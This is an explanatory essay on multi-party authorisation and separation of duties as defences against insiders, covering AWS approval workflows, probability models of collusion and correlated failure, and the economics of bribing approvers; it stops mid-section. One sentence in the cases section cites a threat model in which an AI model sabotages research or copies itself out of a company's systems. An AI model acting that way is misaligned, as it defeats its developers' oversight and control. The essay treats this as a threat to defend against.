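# Multi-party authorisation as a defence against insiders: how requiring several approvers works and where collusion defeats it

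## What multi-party authorisation is and which insiders it is meant to stop

Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action goes ahead only after two or more authorised people approve it. A computer system or an office procedure may enforce the rule. Banks apply it to vaults and large payments, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and cloud-computing companies to operations that could destroy or expose a customer's data. Dual control, dual authorisation and the four-eyes principle are other names for much the same thing. The rule is mainly meant to stop compromised insiders, who have legitimate access but act against the organisation by choice, under coercion, or because an outsider controls their account. They already hold the keys and passwords that keep strangers out, so the defence has to require more than one person's keys.

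### One request from start to finish

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers its customers a "logically air-gapped" vault, a store for backup copies that software isolates from the customer's everyday systems. Someone occasionally has a good reason to access the copies. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* gives the example of an engineer who asks to create a "restore access" vault, which opens a route to them.

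AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes the process. The system first checks that the engineer has ordinary permission to attempt the operation. If so, it holds the operation as pending, opens an approval session and emails the approvers. Suppose there are five approvers and the customer requires three approvals. Each approver opens a web portal that shows who made the request, the operation, the time, the account and region the request came from, and the requester's comment. The approver then approves or rejects the request. Since February 2026, approvers must also enter a six-digit code, sent by email, within ten minutes (AWS, 2026).

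The system carries out the operation automatically after the third approval, without waiting for the other two approvers. It uses the engineer's permissions, and only if the engineer still has them. If the third approval does not arrive within 24 hours, the request fails, because AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* counts a missing response as a rejection.

The approvers in this sequence judge a description that the engineer partly wrote. The system counts their votes but cannot detect whether any of them called the engineer to ask what the restore was for.

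### Terms

The engineer is asking for an *override*, an action that sets aside a normal protection, such as unlocking a barred door or granting access to a sealed system. The engineer is the *requester*, the person or program that asks for the action. An *approver* is a person or program whose consent the action needs. The three approvals required out of five are a *quorum*. The general form is a *k-of-n* rule, under which any k of the n named approvers suffice. For the backup vault, AWS requires a team of three to twenty approvers and at least two approvals. Naming more approvers than the quorum needs lets urgent work go ahead when one of them is away, but it also means a dishonest requester has to win over only the k most pliable people on the list.

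The usual form in finance is *maker-checker*, in which one employee, the maker, enters a transaction and a second, the checker, releases it. The requester counts as one of the two people. In the vault example, the quorum is in addition to the requester, so a successful request involves four people if the engineer is not on the approval team. Two organisations that both claim "two-person" control may therefore differ in how many people must go wrong before harm follows.

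The *two-person rule*, the physical form of multi-party authorisation, requires two authorised people to be present, or to act together, throughout. Someone in the room can watch what the other person does, whereas a remote approver sees only what the other person proposes to do. The British bank Monzo (2023) uses an arrangement somewhere between the two. When its engineers need to make unplanned changes during an incident, a pair of them raise their access together, and a small broker program issues them short-lived credentials. They jointly authorise a period of access rather than each command typed during it.

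*Separation of duties* means splitting a task so that no one person can carry out all its steps. Ross Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes two ways of doing this. Under dual control, two or more people jointly authorise the same transaction, while functional separation gives different people complementary parts of it. In corporate purchasing, for instance, a manager decides to buy, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice to the order and the delivery record, and an accounts manager signs the cheque. The store clerk has seen whether the goods arrived, but approvers under dual control may all be reading the same screen. A second approver can therefore add less independent knowledge than someone doing a different part of the task.

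### From joint custody to a written standard

The practice is much older than computers. Anderson recounts that in the ancient Middle East, a warehouse keeper sealed clay tokens inside a clay envelope to record a farmer's deposit, and broke the seal in front of a witness when the farmer came to collect. Double-entry bookkeeping, which historians have traced to twelfth-century examples in Cairo, records every transaction in two books. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so most frauds needed at least two people. Banks extended the idea to locks, giving two employees different keys to one vault or different parts of its combination. Joint custody of this kind remains routine. The FDIC, the US bank supervisor, lists it among the satisfactory controls for vaults, night depositories and cash machines in its checklist for examiners, *Other Assets and Liabilities*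 (2018).

Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information, including separation of privilege. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key. Once it is locked, the owner can keep the keys in different places and make different people, programs or organisations responsible for them. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing cases.

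The argument holds only if the keys are kept separately. Two keys in the same drawer protect no better than one, and the same is true of two approvers who take instructions from the same person.

The control that security staff now cite most directly is AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. It requires organisations to enforce dual authorisation for whatever privileged commands or other actions they specify. NIST explains that dual authorisation, which it also calls two-person control, reduces the risk from insiders, and that an action under it needs the consent of two people with the right authority. Such people may still collude, meaning that those whose consent was meant to be independent agree to let through an action they should refuse. NIST therefore advises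 organisations to think about rotating the job of approving among different staff. It also cautions them to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

NIST does not say which actions should require the control, how often to rotate approvers, or what would make two approvers independent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states. It repeats the text of AC-3(2) and partly addresses which actions should require the control, emphasising operations that involve the most sensitive AI models or the cryptographic keys protecting them.

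### Approval before the act, and the alternatives

Approval prevents damage because a refusal stops the action before it happens. Auditing takes place afterwards. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, describes the purpose of auditing as detecting misuse of authority, whether by a malicious operator, an outsider with stolen credentials or rogue software. Because the act has already taken place, an audit can draw on evidence that no approver has, but it cannot recover data that has already left the organisation.

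Anderson explains the choice between them by how soon an organisation would notice a loss and how much it could recover. A bank cashier can easily pocket cash, so the bank counts it every day, which is often enough to deter theft. Fraud involving a letter of guarantee takes longer to discover. Suppose a crook corruptly obtains a guarantee from bank A and uses it to borrow from bank B. Bank B watches the loan account, but bank A's money is at risk, and bank A learns of the problem only when the crook defaults. By then he has had plenty of time to empty the account. Two managers should therefore have to approve the guarantee before it leaves bank A. The same reasoning applies to any act that is hard to reverse and slow to be discovered.

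Job rotation and vetting apply to people rather than to particular requests. Rotation moves staff between posts so that nobody controls one process for long and successors may notice what their predecessors did. NIST's advice on rotating approvers is a narrow use of it. Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people out of sensitive posts, but someone who passes can later fall into debt, develop a grievance or be threatened. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because private companies can vet staff only to a limited depth against sophisticated adversaries.

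### Rules in machinery and rules kept by habit

A firm may require two signatures on a contract and rely on its staff to refuse a document that has only one. Or it may build the requirement into a mechanism, as AWS does when it holds an operation until enough approvers have agreed, or as a vault-maker does with two locks. Staff tend to make exceptions when they are hurried or when the person asking is senior, but a mechanism applies the rule regardless. For operations on AI models, Thiergart and colleagues call for technical enforcement, either through an approval system or by dividing a cryptographic secret among several holders.

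The people who maintain approval software may be able to bypass it. Anderson warns that in some bookkeeping software, the separation of duties "may be just a skin in the user interface". If all the ledgers are views of one database, a technician with an editing tool can change the underlying records without the second approver ever receiving a request. Staff also find actions that the approval rule doesn't cover. At one bank that did not audit address changes, a cashier discovered that he could change a customer's address, issue an extra bank card and then change the address back.

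Most organisations also have *emergency access*, or break-glass access, a faster route around the normal approvals for urgent cases. Barrett and colleagues describe a version that bypasses the authorisation system completely, with co-workers reviewing each use afterwards. NIST has a separate control for an "audited override" when there is a threat to life or to an organisation's critical work. That control calls for conditions, designated roles and a record, but not a second person's consent. An organisation with such a route relies on detecting misuse in the cases the route covers, and Barrett and colleagues caution that its use can become routine without a strong culture of auditing.

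### Seven cases

"Insider threat" covers situations that need quite different defences. The table separates seven of them, assuming that a system enforces the quorum and no emergency route is open.

| Case | What happens | Does the rule address it by design? |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious insider | A single person with legitimate access sets out to do harm | Yes |
| One insider under coercion | Someone forces a single person to misuse their access | Yes |
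| One stolen account | An outsider acts through a single person's credentials | Yes, if the other approvers' accounts remain safe |
| A deceived approver | An honest approver consents because of a false account of the request | In part |
| An approver who does not look | An honest approver consents without checking | No |
| Collusion | Two or more people agree to let a forbidden action through | Only while the colluders fall short of the quorum |
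| A superior who can change the rule | Someone above the approvers replaces them, lowers the quorum or switches the control off | Only if changes to the rule need approval too |

Multi-party authorisation exists to stop malicious insiders, who need not be human. Thiergart and colleagues identify a distinct form of insider threat in which an AI model tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of a company's systems.

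Multi-party authorisation also limits what can be gained by coercing an insider, because a threat against one person yields only one approval. NIST's category of high-risk users includes both people who intend harm and those "through whom adversaries will cause harm", and it calls for organisations to disable their accounts promptly. That works only if someone discovers the risk, whereas requiring several approvers works even if nobody does. It may also protect staff, since there is less reason to threaten someone who cannot carry out the action alone.

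Software companies now stress the threat of stolen accounts. *Multi-party Approval*, a guide from the data-storage company Snowflake, describes an intruder who takes over one administrator's account and uses it to turn off login checks or deactivate encryption keys, which could leave all of a customer's data unreadable. Requiring a second approver blocks this only if the intruder cannot also become that approver. AWS emails approvers a code for this reason. Before the code was added, AWS explains, an administrator of the identity system could reset an approver's credentials and vote in the approver's name. One account could in effect supply several approvals. The code prevents this as long as the administrator does not also control the approvers' mailboxes.

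Deception is harder to classify. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among the single failures that two keys should withstand, and they are right if a requester has to tell each approver a separate lie. But a requester can also deceive the whole team with one plausible comment. That would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or influence makes several approvers fail together, and adding approvers who rely on the same comment does little to prevent it.

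A quorum also doesn't measure how carefully each approver reviewed the request. Counting silence as rejection handles approvers who ignore the email, but when an approver opens it and clicks "approve" out of habit, that vote looks the same as a careful one.

Separation of duties is limited when people conspire. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces NIST's text, it helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". A quorum raises the number of people a plot must include, but offers no resistance once that many take part. Rotating approvers helps if a requester cannot predict or choose who will be on duty, but much less if the requester can wait for an accomplice's turn. Under a plain k-of-n rule, where any approver may respond, accomplices can answer first.

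The superior defeats the control without persuading any approver. Designers can also require approval for changes to the rule itself, as AWS does. Once an AWS approval team is active, an administrator needs the team's approval to change its members or threshold, or to delete it. This protects against a superior who acts through the software, but one who decides the approvers' pay and promotion may be able to pressure them directly.

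## How much risk each extra approver removes

A quorum sets how many people must wrongly approve a bad request before it goes through. The protection it gives depends on how often each person does this and whether they tend to do it together. A small probability model can show how these factors combine. Its inputs are illustrative, so the comparisons between results matter more than the exact values.

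### Approvers who fail independently

Suppose someone submits a request that the approvers ought to refuse. An approver may be corrupt, with probability c, and approve it knowingly. Or the approver may be honest but inattentive and miss what is wrong with it. Call the probability that an honest approver does this m. The probability that a given approver lets the request through is then

q = c + (1 − c)m

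The miss rate is multiplied by (1 − c) because it applies only to honest approvers. If one approver in a hundred is corrupt and honest approvers miss three bad requests in ten, q is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3, or 0.307.

If approvers fail independently, meaning that one person's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the probability that k of them all fail is qᵏ. This is about 0.094 for two approvers and 0.029 for three. If corruption were the only way to fail, q would be 0.01 and two approvers would both fail once in 10,000 bad requests. With inattention included, both are more than 900 times as likely to fail.

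Inattention can therefore matter far more than corruption. With two approvers, eliminating corruption would reduce the risk only from 9.4% to 9%, while halving the rate of missed problems would reduce it to 2.5%. Vetting targets c, whereas clearer requests, lighter workloads and more review time target m, which studies of second checkers try to measure.

A thief with an accomplice among the approvers can count on that approver's vote, but one who relies on inattention risks a refusal. How much that risk deters the thief depends on what happens after a refusal. If two honest approvers each miss 30% of bad requests, independently of one another, both will miss a given one 9% of the time. If nobody investigates refusals and each attempt is independent of the others, a thief who tries ten times has a 61% chance of getting at least one request through.

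### Approvers who fail together

The formula qᵏ falls quickly as k rises, but only because it leaves out common-cause failures. Let r be the probability that a single event, such as a manager's instruction to approve, makes every approver fail. With probability 1 − r no such event happens and the approvers fail independently, so the total risk is

r + (1 − r)qᵏ

The table gives the result for different numbers of approvers, with q at 0.307 except in the column for corruption alone.

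| Approvers required | Corruption alone | Corruption and inattention | With a 1% common cause | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30.7% | 31.4% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9.4% | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.27% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 | effectively zero | 0.0007% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Adding one more approver to a group of k reduces the risk by (1 − r)qᵏ(1 − q). If r, the probability of a common cause, is 1%, a third approver removes about 6.5 percentage points and a fifth only 0.6. By the tenth, almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, which more approvers cannot reduce. The organisation would do better to lower r, for example by giving approvers separate sources of information.

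Reliability engineers have long encountered the same limit in machinery. In the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) attributes about a tenth of all failures to common causes and concludes that adding identical units beyond the first two or three usually helps little. The lecture slides *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give an example with ten components that each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables the whole set, the probability is about 10⁻⁴. The slides also list human common causes, including "following a mistaken leader" and repeating a faulty procedure on every component.

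Engineers call the shared fraction of failures beta. If Jones's one-tenth applied to approvers who each fail 30.7% of the time, shared failures would occur about 3% of the time, and no quorum could reduce the risk below that. But there is no reason to expect the equipment figure to hold for people, who may take orders from the same manager and read each other's comments.

A common cause may also affect only some approvers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) covers such cases with an alpha-factor model, which uses past failures to estimate how often one component fails alone, how often two fail together, and so on. In an example with three approvers, 90% of each person's failures might happen alone, 7% with one colleague and 3% with both. All three would then fail together about 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% if their failures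 were independent. An organisation could in principle estimate these fractions by sending approvers test requests they should refuse and recording who approves each one.

Components or approvers that differ on paper can still fail for the same reason. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps both failed at the packing. Likewise, approvers from legal, finance and engineering may all rely on one summary that the requester wrote. Distance does seem to help with equipment. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units.

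Safety analysts have also tried to quantify dependence between human errors. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method from the early 1980s, raises the estimated chance of a second error once a first has occurred. It treats a fraction *a* of cases as certain to fail and the rest as independent, so the chance of a second error rises from *q* to *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. The fraction is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. If the chance that one approver fails, *q*, is 0.307, two approvers would both fail 10.5% of the time under low dependence, 12.5% under moderate and 20% under high. A highly dependent second approver would therefore remove only about a third of the risk, while an independent one would remove more than two-thirds.

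Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that THERP's developers documented no technical basis for these percentages and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Using errors by students operating a simulated nuclear plant, Yang and Park estimated dependence at about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rested on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, out of at most 16, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are poor evidence about dependence between two colleagues. They do suggest that a single standard value for dependence would be hard to defend.

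Approvers' failures can be dependent even when the approvers never communicate. Suppose honest approvers miss 10% of bad requests on quiet days and 50% on busy ones, and half of all days are busy. The average is still 30%, but two approvers working on the same day both fail 13% of the time instead of 9.4%. With five approvers the risk is 1.6%, about six times what the independence formula gives. A requester who waits for a busy day has a 26% chance of getting past two approvers. Organisations that schedule big releases or payments for the end of the quarter may unintentionally create these conditions. The number of approvers may also affect m, since people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too.

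When such failures are possible, unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it appears. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes cases in archaeology, legal evidence and the testing of prime numbers for cryptography where agreement should reduce confidence. It reports that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to achieve. The same reasoning applies to approval logs. If a careful approver queries one sound request in twenty, the chance of their approving 100 sound requests in a row is only about 0.6%, so an unbroken run of that length is a reason to suspect that the approver has stopped checking.

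### How many people could approve, and who chooses

So far the approvers have been a fixed group, but organisations usually draw them from a larger pool. A bigger pool is more likely to contain accomplices. Suppose each person is corrupt with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and a theft needs a corrupt requester and one corrupt approver. The chance that at least two corrupt people exist is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

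1 − 0.99ᴺ − N × 0.01 × 0.99ᴺ⁻¹

If each person independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that a pool contains at least two corrupt people is about 0.4% for 10 people and 26% for 100. While the pool is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the risk, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of people. Requiring more approvers reduces the risk. If a theft needs a corrupt requester and three corrupt approvers, the chance that a pool of 100 contains at least four corrupt people is about 1.8%.

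The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because two corrupt people may not know about each other or may want different things. But it also assumes that people become corrupt independently. Once one person is corrupt, a second is more likely if the first sets out to recruit colleagues or if an outside group is targeting the whole team.

Security scholars have debated a similar question about guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), questioned calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly because a larger force is more likely to include someone working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted this but replied that a small force may be too small to keep two people at every critical task. A larger one can apply the two-person rule, so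 that a single traitor is no longer enough to cause a catastrophe. Extra people can therefore reduce the risk if the organisation uses them to require joint action, but they add to it if each can act alone.

The quality of recruits may fall as the pool grows. Bunn warned that pressure to hire guards quickly could weaken background checks, and cited interviews suggesting that this had happened at some US plants. In the pool calculation, going from 10 to 20 people raises the chance of two corrupt members from 0.4% to 1.7%. If faster hiring also doubles each person's chance of being corrupt, the chance rises to 6%. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force that grows while the capacity to supervise it stays the same. Security improved at first, then declined as infiltrators accumulated. He assumed that infiltration becomes easier as supervision falls behind, so the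 simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is.

How much an accomplice helps a corrupt requester depends largely on who selects the approver. Suppose the requester has 99 colleagues, exactly one of whom is an accomplice, and the rule requires one approval. If the requester chooses the approver, the request is certain to go through, because the requester can pick the accomplice. If the system chooses at random, the chance of picking the accomplice is 1 in 99.

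Random assignment leaves a 1 in 99 chance of drawing the accomplice, but the total risk is higher because the other 98 colleagues can still be inattentive. If they miss 30% of bad requests, the request goes through about 31% of the time. Random assignment therefore removes most of the benefit of having an accomplice but doesn't make approvers check more carefully. The system must also prevent the requester from rejecting the assigned approver. If people can cancel and resubmit requests until they get the approver they want, this requester has a better-than-even chance of drawing the accomplice within 69 attempts.

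Choosing approvers at random also helps against requesters who have no accomplice but know their colleagues' habits. Suppose half the approvers miss 10% of bad requests, the other half miss 50%, and 1% of each group is corrupt. Two approvers drawn at random from a large pool will both approve a bad request about 9.4% of the time. A requester who picks two careless approvers from the same pool succeeds 26% of the time.

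### The price in availability

Each additional required approval makes legitimate work more likely to stall. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time and absences are independent, both members of a pair are reachable 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Adding a third eligible approver while still requiring only two approvals raises the chance that enough approvers are reachable to 97%, because the request stalls only when at least two of the three are away.

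Spare approvers weaken security, but the formula qᵏ does not account for this because it applies only when exactly k people see the request and all of them must approve. When three people see it and any two approvals suffice, a dishonest requester needs only two of the three to fail, and there are three possible pairs. The next table assumes that each approver fails independently with probability 0.307. Its last column also assumes that everyone named responds and that one person's refusal does not block the others.

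| Approvals required | Enough approvers reachable | Bad request goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 31% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 9.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 2.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 17% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3.4% |

Moving from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3 more than doubles the chance that a bad request succeeds. On these assumptions, 3-of-5 is also much weaker than 3-of-3, although both require three approvals. The 4-of-5 rule does better than a single approver on both measures, but each request takes up to five people's time. An organisation could reduce the added risk from spare approvers by contacting them only when someone is away, or by letting one refusal stop the request. But a refusal helps only if it arrives in time, and AWS's system acts as soon as it has enough approvals.

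Absences can also have a common cause. A public holiday or an email outage may make all five approvers unreachable at once, so the 99% for 3-of-5 is probably optimistic. This is one reason organisations keep emergency access.

Designers of cryptocurrency wallets face the same trade-off when they decide how many keys a payment should need. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) models an owner who weighs the chance of holding enough keys to spend the money against the chance that an attacker does. Raising the threshold makes both less likely. The model multiplies the two probabilities, assuming they are independent. That assumption suits a thief who copies a key without the owner losing it, but not a treacherous key-holder, who can give a key to the thief and also refuse to sign for the owner.

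Keys and people also fail in different ways, which a simple count of approvals doesn't reflect. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) calculates failure rates for wallets whose keys can be lost or leaked. The regular keys each had a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking. Adding two keys that were never lost but leaked 30% of the time cut the failure rate by about a factor of ten. When the extra keys were easy to lose but never leaked, the best design accepted either any one of the extra keys or a majority of the regular keys. The result suggests that a good rule need not give every approver the same weight, though few organisations could say that an approver is incorruptible.

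### What a formal separation-of-duty rule guarantees

The probabilities above take for granted that the required number of people really is required. In a large organisation this is not obvious, since employees accumulate permissions and one person may end up able to carry out several steps of a task. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, gave a precise condition for ruling this out. Their constraint lists the n permissions that a sensitive task needs, together with a number k, which is greater than 1 and no larger than n. It holds if no k − 1 users together have all n permissions. In symbols, for every choice of users u₁ to uₖ₋₁,

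perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

The left-hand side is everything those users can do between them, and it must never cover the whole list. Li and colleagues call this condition k-out-of-n static separation of duty, while Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, call it q-out-of-m. In both names the larger number is the number of permissions, whereas in a k-of-n quorum it is the number of approvers.

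Li and colleagues give the example of a purchase with four steps: placing the order, checking the invoice, confirming that the goods arrived and authorising payment. The company requires at least three people overall, and different people to order and to pay. Alice belongs to the warehouse and finance departments, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Neither can both order and pay, so the company meets its two-person requirement. But together they can complete all four steps, which breaks the three-person requirement. Checking each employee separately would not reveal the problem.

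The usual remedy is to make some roles mutually exclusive. If nobody may hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles, those three steps need three different people. Checking that each employee obeys such a rule is quick. But Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of role rules enforces the intended separation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking directly that a task needs at least k people is equally hard in general, but manageable when k is small. For k = 2, a program only has to examine each user's permissions in turn.

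Under a static constraint, nobody who can initiate payments may authorise one, even if they have never initiated any. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, considered this too rigid for some businesses. They described a dynamic alternative in which the same person may do both jobs but may not authorise a payment they initiated. The system then has to record who performed each step.

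Without that history, a transfer between jobs can defeat the static rule. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses his permission to order and then gains permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Job rotation allows this unless the system tracks unfinished transactions or closes them before the transfer.

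Separation of duties also makes work more likely to stall when staff are absent. Bergé and colleagues discuss resiliency policies, which require that work can continue when a limited number of people are absent. An office of three whose payments need three different people cannot meet such a policy for even one absence. It has to recruit, relax the separation or accept that payments will sometimes wait.

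The constraint guarantees that no group smaller than k holds all the permissions. It doesn't guarantee that a group of k is honest, or that k user accounts belong to k independent people. Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another, but an administrator who can reset other users' passwords violates that assumption.

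## Why approvers collude or stop checking

An approver's chances of being corrupt and of missing a bad request depend on what they stand to gain or lose and on what they expect the other approvers to do, though we have treated both chances as fixed so far. Economists have modelled the bribes that might persuade an approver to collude, and security scholars have debated whether people check less carefully when others are checking too.

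### A reward to match the bribe

Much of the economic work on collusion inside organisations builds on a 1986 model by Jean Tirole, in which a principal owns a firm, an agent does the work and a supervisor watches the agent. As Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, only the agent knows for certain whether working conditions are good or bad. In good conditions the agent can slack off and blame bad conditions for the low output, so the principal has to pay a bonus for high output. If the supervisor proves that conditions are good, the principal no longer needs to pay the bonus. The supervisor doesn't always find proof, and can hide it but not invent it. The agent therefore has a reason to bribe the supervisor to hide proof, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing.

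In Tirole's solution, the principal makes an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the largest bribe the agent would pay. Laffont (1997) points out in *Collusion et information asymétrique* that the reward can be smaller than the bribe, because an illicit deal carries risks. If a supervisor values a $50,000 bribe at only $30,000 after allowing for the chance of discovery or a double-cross, a reward of just over $30,000 is enough. The principal can also reduce what the colluders stand to gain, or make their deals riskier and more costly.

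In an approval system, the requester is the agent and the approver is the supervisor. An organisation can reward approvers who report improper approaches from requesters, cap the amount that one approval can release, or assign approvers at random so that the requester has to approach a stranger.

Rewards have drawbacks. A supervisor who dislikes risk wants extra pay for accepting an income that depends on what evidence turns up. If the supervisor will bear no risk at all, the principal has to remove the agent's bonus instead, and the agent works less. Large rewards could also invite fraud, in which a requester and an approver stage a bribe attempt, report it and split the money. Tirole excludes this by assuming that supervisors cannot fabricate evidence, which is more plausible for production records than for a private conversation between colleagues.

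The agent may also pay the supervisor to stop monitoring, before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added such deals in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and found that the principal can ignore them when monitoring takes little effort and is likely to produce information. Many approvals don't meet these conditions, since a proper review of a complicated request can take hours. An approver who has agreed not to look never learns anything incriminating and can later claim to have been careless.

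### What colluders do not know about each other

Tirole assumed that the agent knows exactly what the supervisor has found, and that the two can enforce their deal even though it is illegal. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, dropped the first assumption and let colluders keep private information from each other. Colluders then have to bargain without knowing what the other would accept, so some deals that would benefit both fail.

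Collusion can fail because the requester doesn't know how large a bribe the approver would accept. Suppose a requester would gain $100,000 from a bad request and needs one approver, whose minimum bribe the requester thinks is equally likely to be $20,000 or $80,000. Offering $80,000 always succeeds and leaves the requester $20,000. Offering $20,000 succeeds half the time and leaves $80,000, for an average of $40,000. The requester therefore does better with the low offer, which fails half the time even though both people could have profited from a higher one. Close colleagues have a better idea of each other's price, which is a reason to prefer approvers who don't know the requester well.

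The usual justification for treating side deals as enforceable is that colluders have a long relationship and don't want to spoil it. Mookherjee calls this "handwaving". If that is right, job rotation gives colluders less reason to keep their promises. Experimenters have tested this effect in the laboratory.

Comparing approvers' votes may reveal a careless approver but not a colluding pair, who will vote the same way. In theory, a principal whose agents have even slightly correlated information can get the truth from them at no extra cost by making each one's pay depend on the other's report. However, Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that for a group deciding on a public good, the principal can no longer reach the ideal outcome if the agents coordinate. Mookherjee cites an extension of Tirole's model in which external auditors cross-check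 internal ones who may be colluding with workers.

### The cost of bribing a quorum

Each additional approver gives a dishonest requester another bribe to pay and another chance of being reported. Suppose each person the requester approaches reports it with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and otherwise accepts $20,000, payable if the theft succeeds. Any report stops the theft and costs the requester $150,000. With k approvers, a theft worth V has an expected value to the requester of

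0.7ᵏ(V − 20,000k) − (1 − 0.7ᵏ) × 150,000

| Approvers to bribe | Chance that nobody reports | Expected gain from a $100,000 theft | Expected gain from a $10 million theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $11,000 | $6.9 million |
| 2 | 49% | −$47,000 | $4.8 million |
| 3 | 34% | −$85,000 | $3.3 million |
| 5 | 17% | −$125,000 | $1.5 million |

A second approver makes the smaller theft unprofitable, mostly because that approver might also report the requester. The added risk alone would reduce the requester's expected gain by about $48,000, while the second bribe alone would reduce it by $14,000. But if the approvers are the requester's friends and each reports only 5% of the time, bribing three of them has an expected gain of about $13,000, slightly more than bribing one approver who reports 30% of the time.

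For the $10 million theft, even five approvers are not enough. Approvers would probably ask for more than $20,000, but if three of them each demanded $1 million, the requester would still expect to gain $2.3 million. The organisation would also struggle to outbid the requester. Rewarding an approver with an equal share of the stake may not be enough, because if two of three approvers have already approved the request without checking it, the requester can offer the third almost the whole $10 million.

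Tirole's model has one supervisor. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, considered several regulators, any of whom might collude with the firm they oversee. Dividing oversight among them can leave each with less discretion to abuse, and under some conditions competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. This supports adding overseers even when they may be corrupt, but the benefit comes from splitting the tasks and the information, so the result applies better to separation of duties than to a quorum whose members all see the same request.

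### When the motive is not money

Some approvers have reasons to help a requester that no reward can outweigh. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* gives the failure to remove Sikh bodyguards from her security unit after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists that year as an example of organisations trusting their staff's loyalty too much. People who share a grievance may act together without a bribe, so a second approver with the same grievance adds little protection.

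In an interview with the Stanford News Service (2017), Scott Sagan described members of national security organisations as mostly loyal but "subject to competing pressures, changing loyalties and coercion". He added that betrayals unlikely on any given day become likely over time. If each of 500 employees independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of betraying the organisation in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be over 99%. Coercion is particularly hard to offset with rewards, because they mean little to someone whose family an attacker has threatened.

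An approver's career may also depend on the requester. A promotion worth $15,000 a year for ten years is worth $150,000, and a manager who can grant it doesn't pay for it personally. The manager doesn't have to offer anything improper, so the approver may have nothing to report. In Tirole's terms, the approver receives a large bribe at almost no risk. Laffont notes that sociologists have long described "vertical cliques" between people at different levels, such as a foreman and some of the workers. The best remedy is probably to choose approvers whose pay and promotion the requester doesn't influence.

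### Leniency for the first to confess

After a corrupt deal, everyone involved has information that could expose the others. But most countries punish the giver and the taker of a bribe equally, and *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control* (2016) argues that this gives them all a reason to stay silent. Punishing some of them less severely gives those people a reason to talk.

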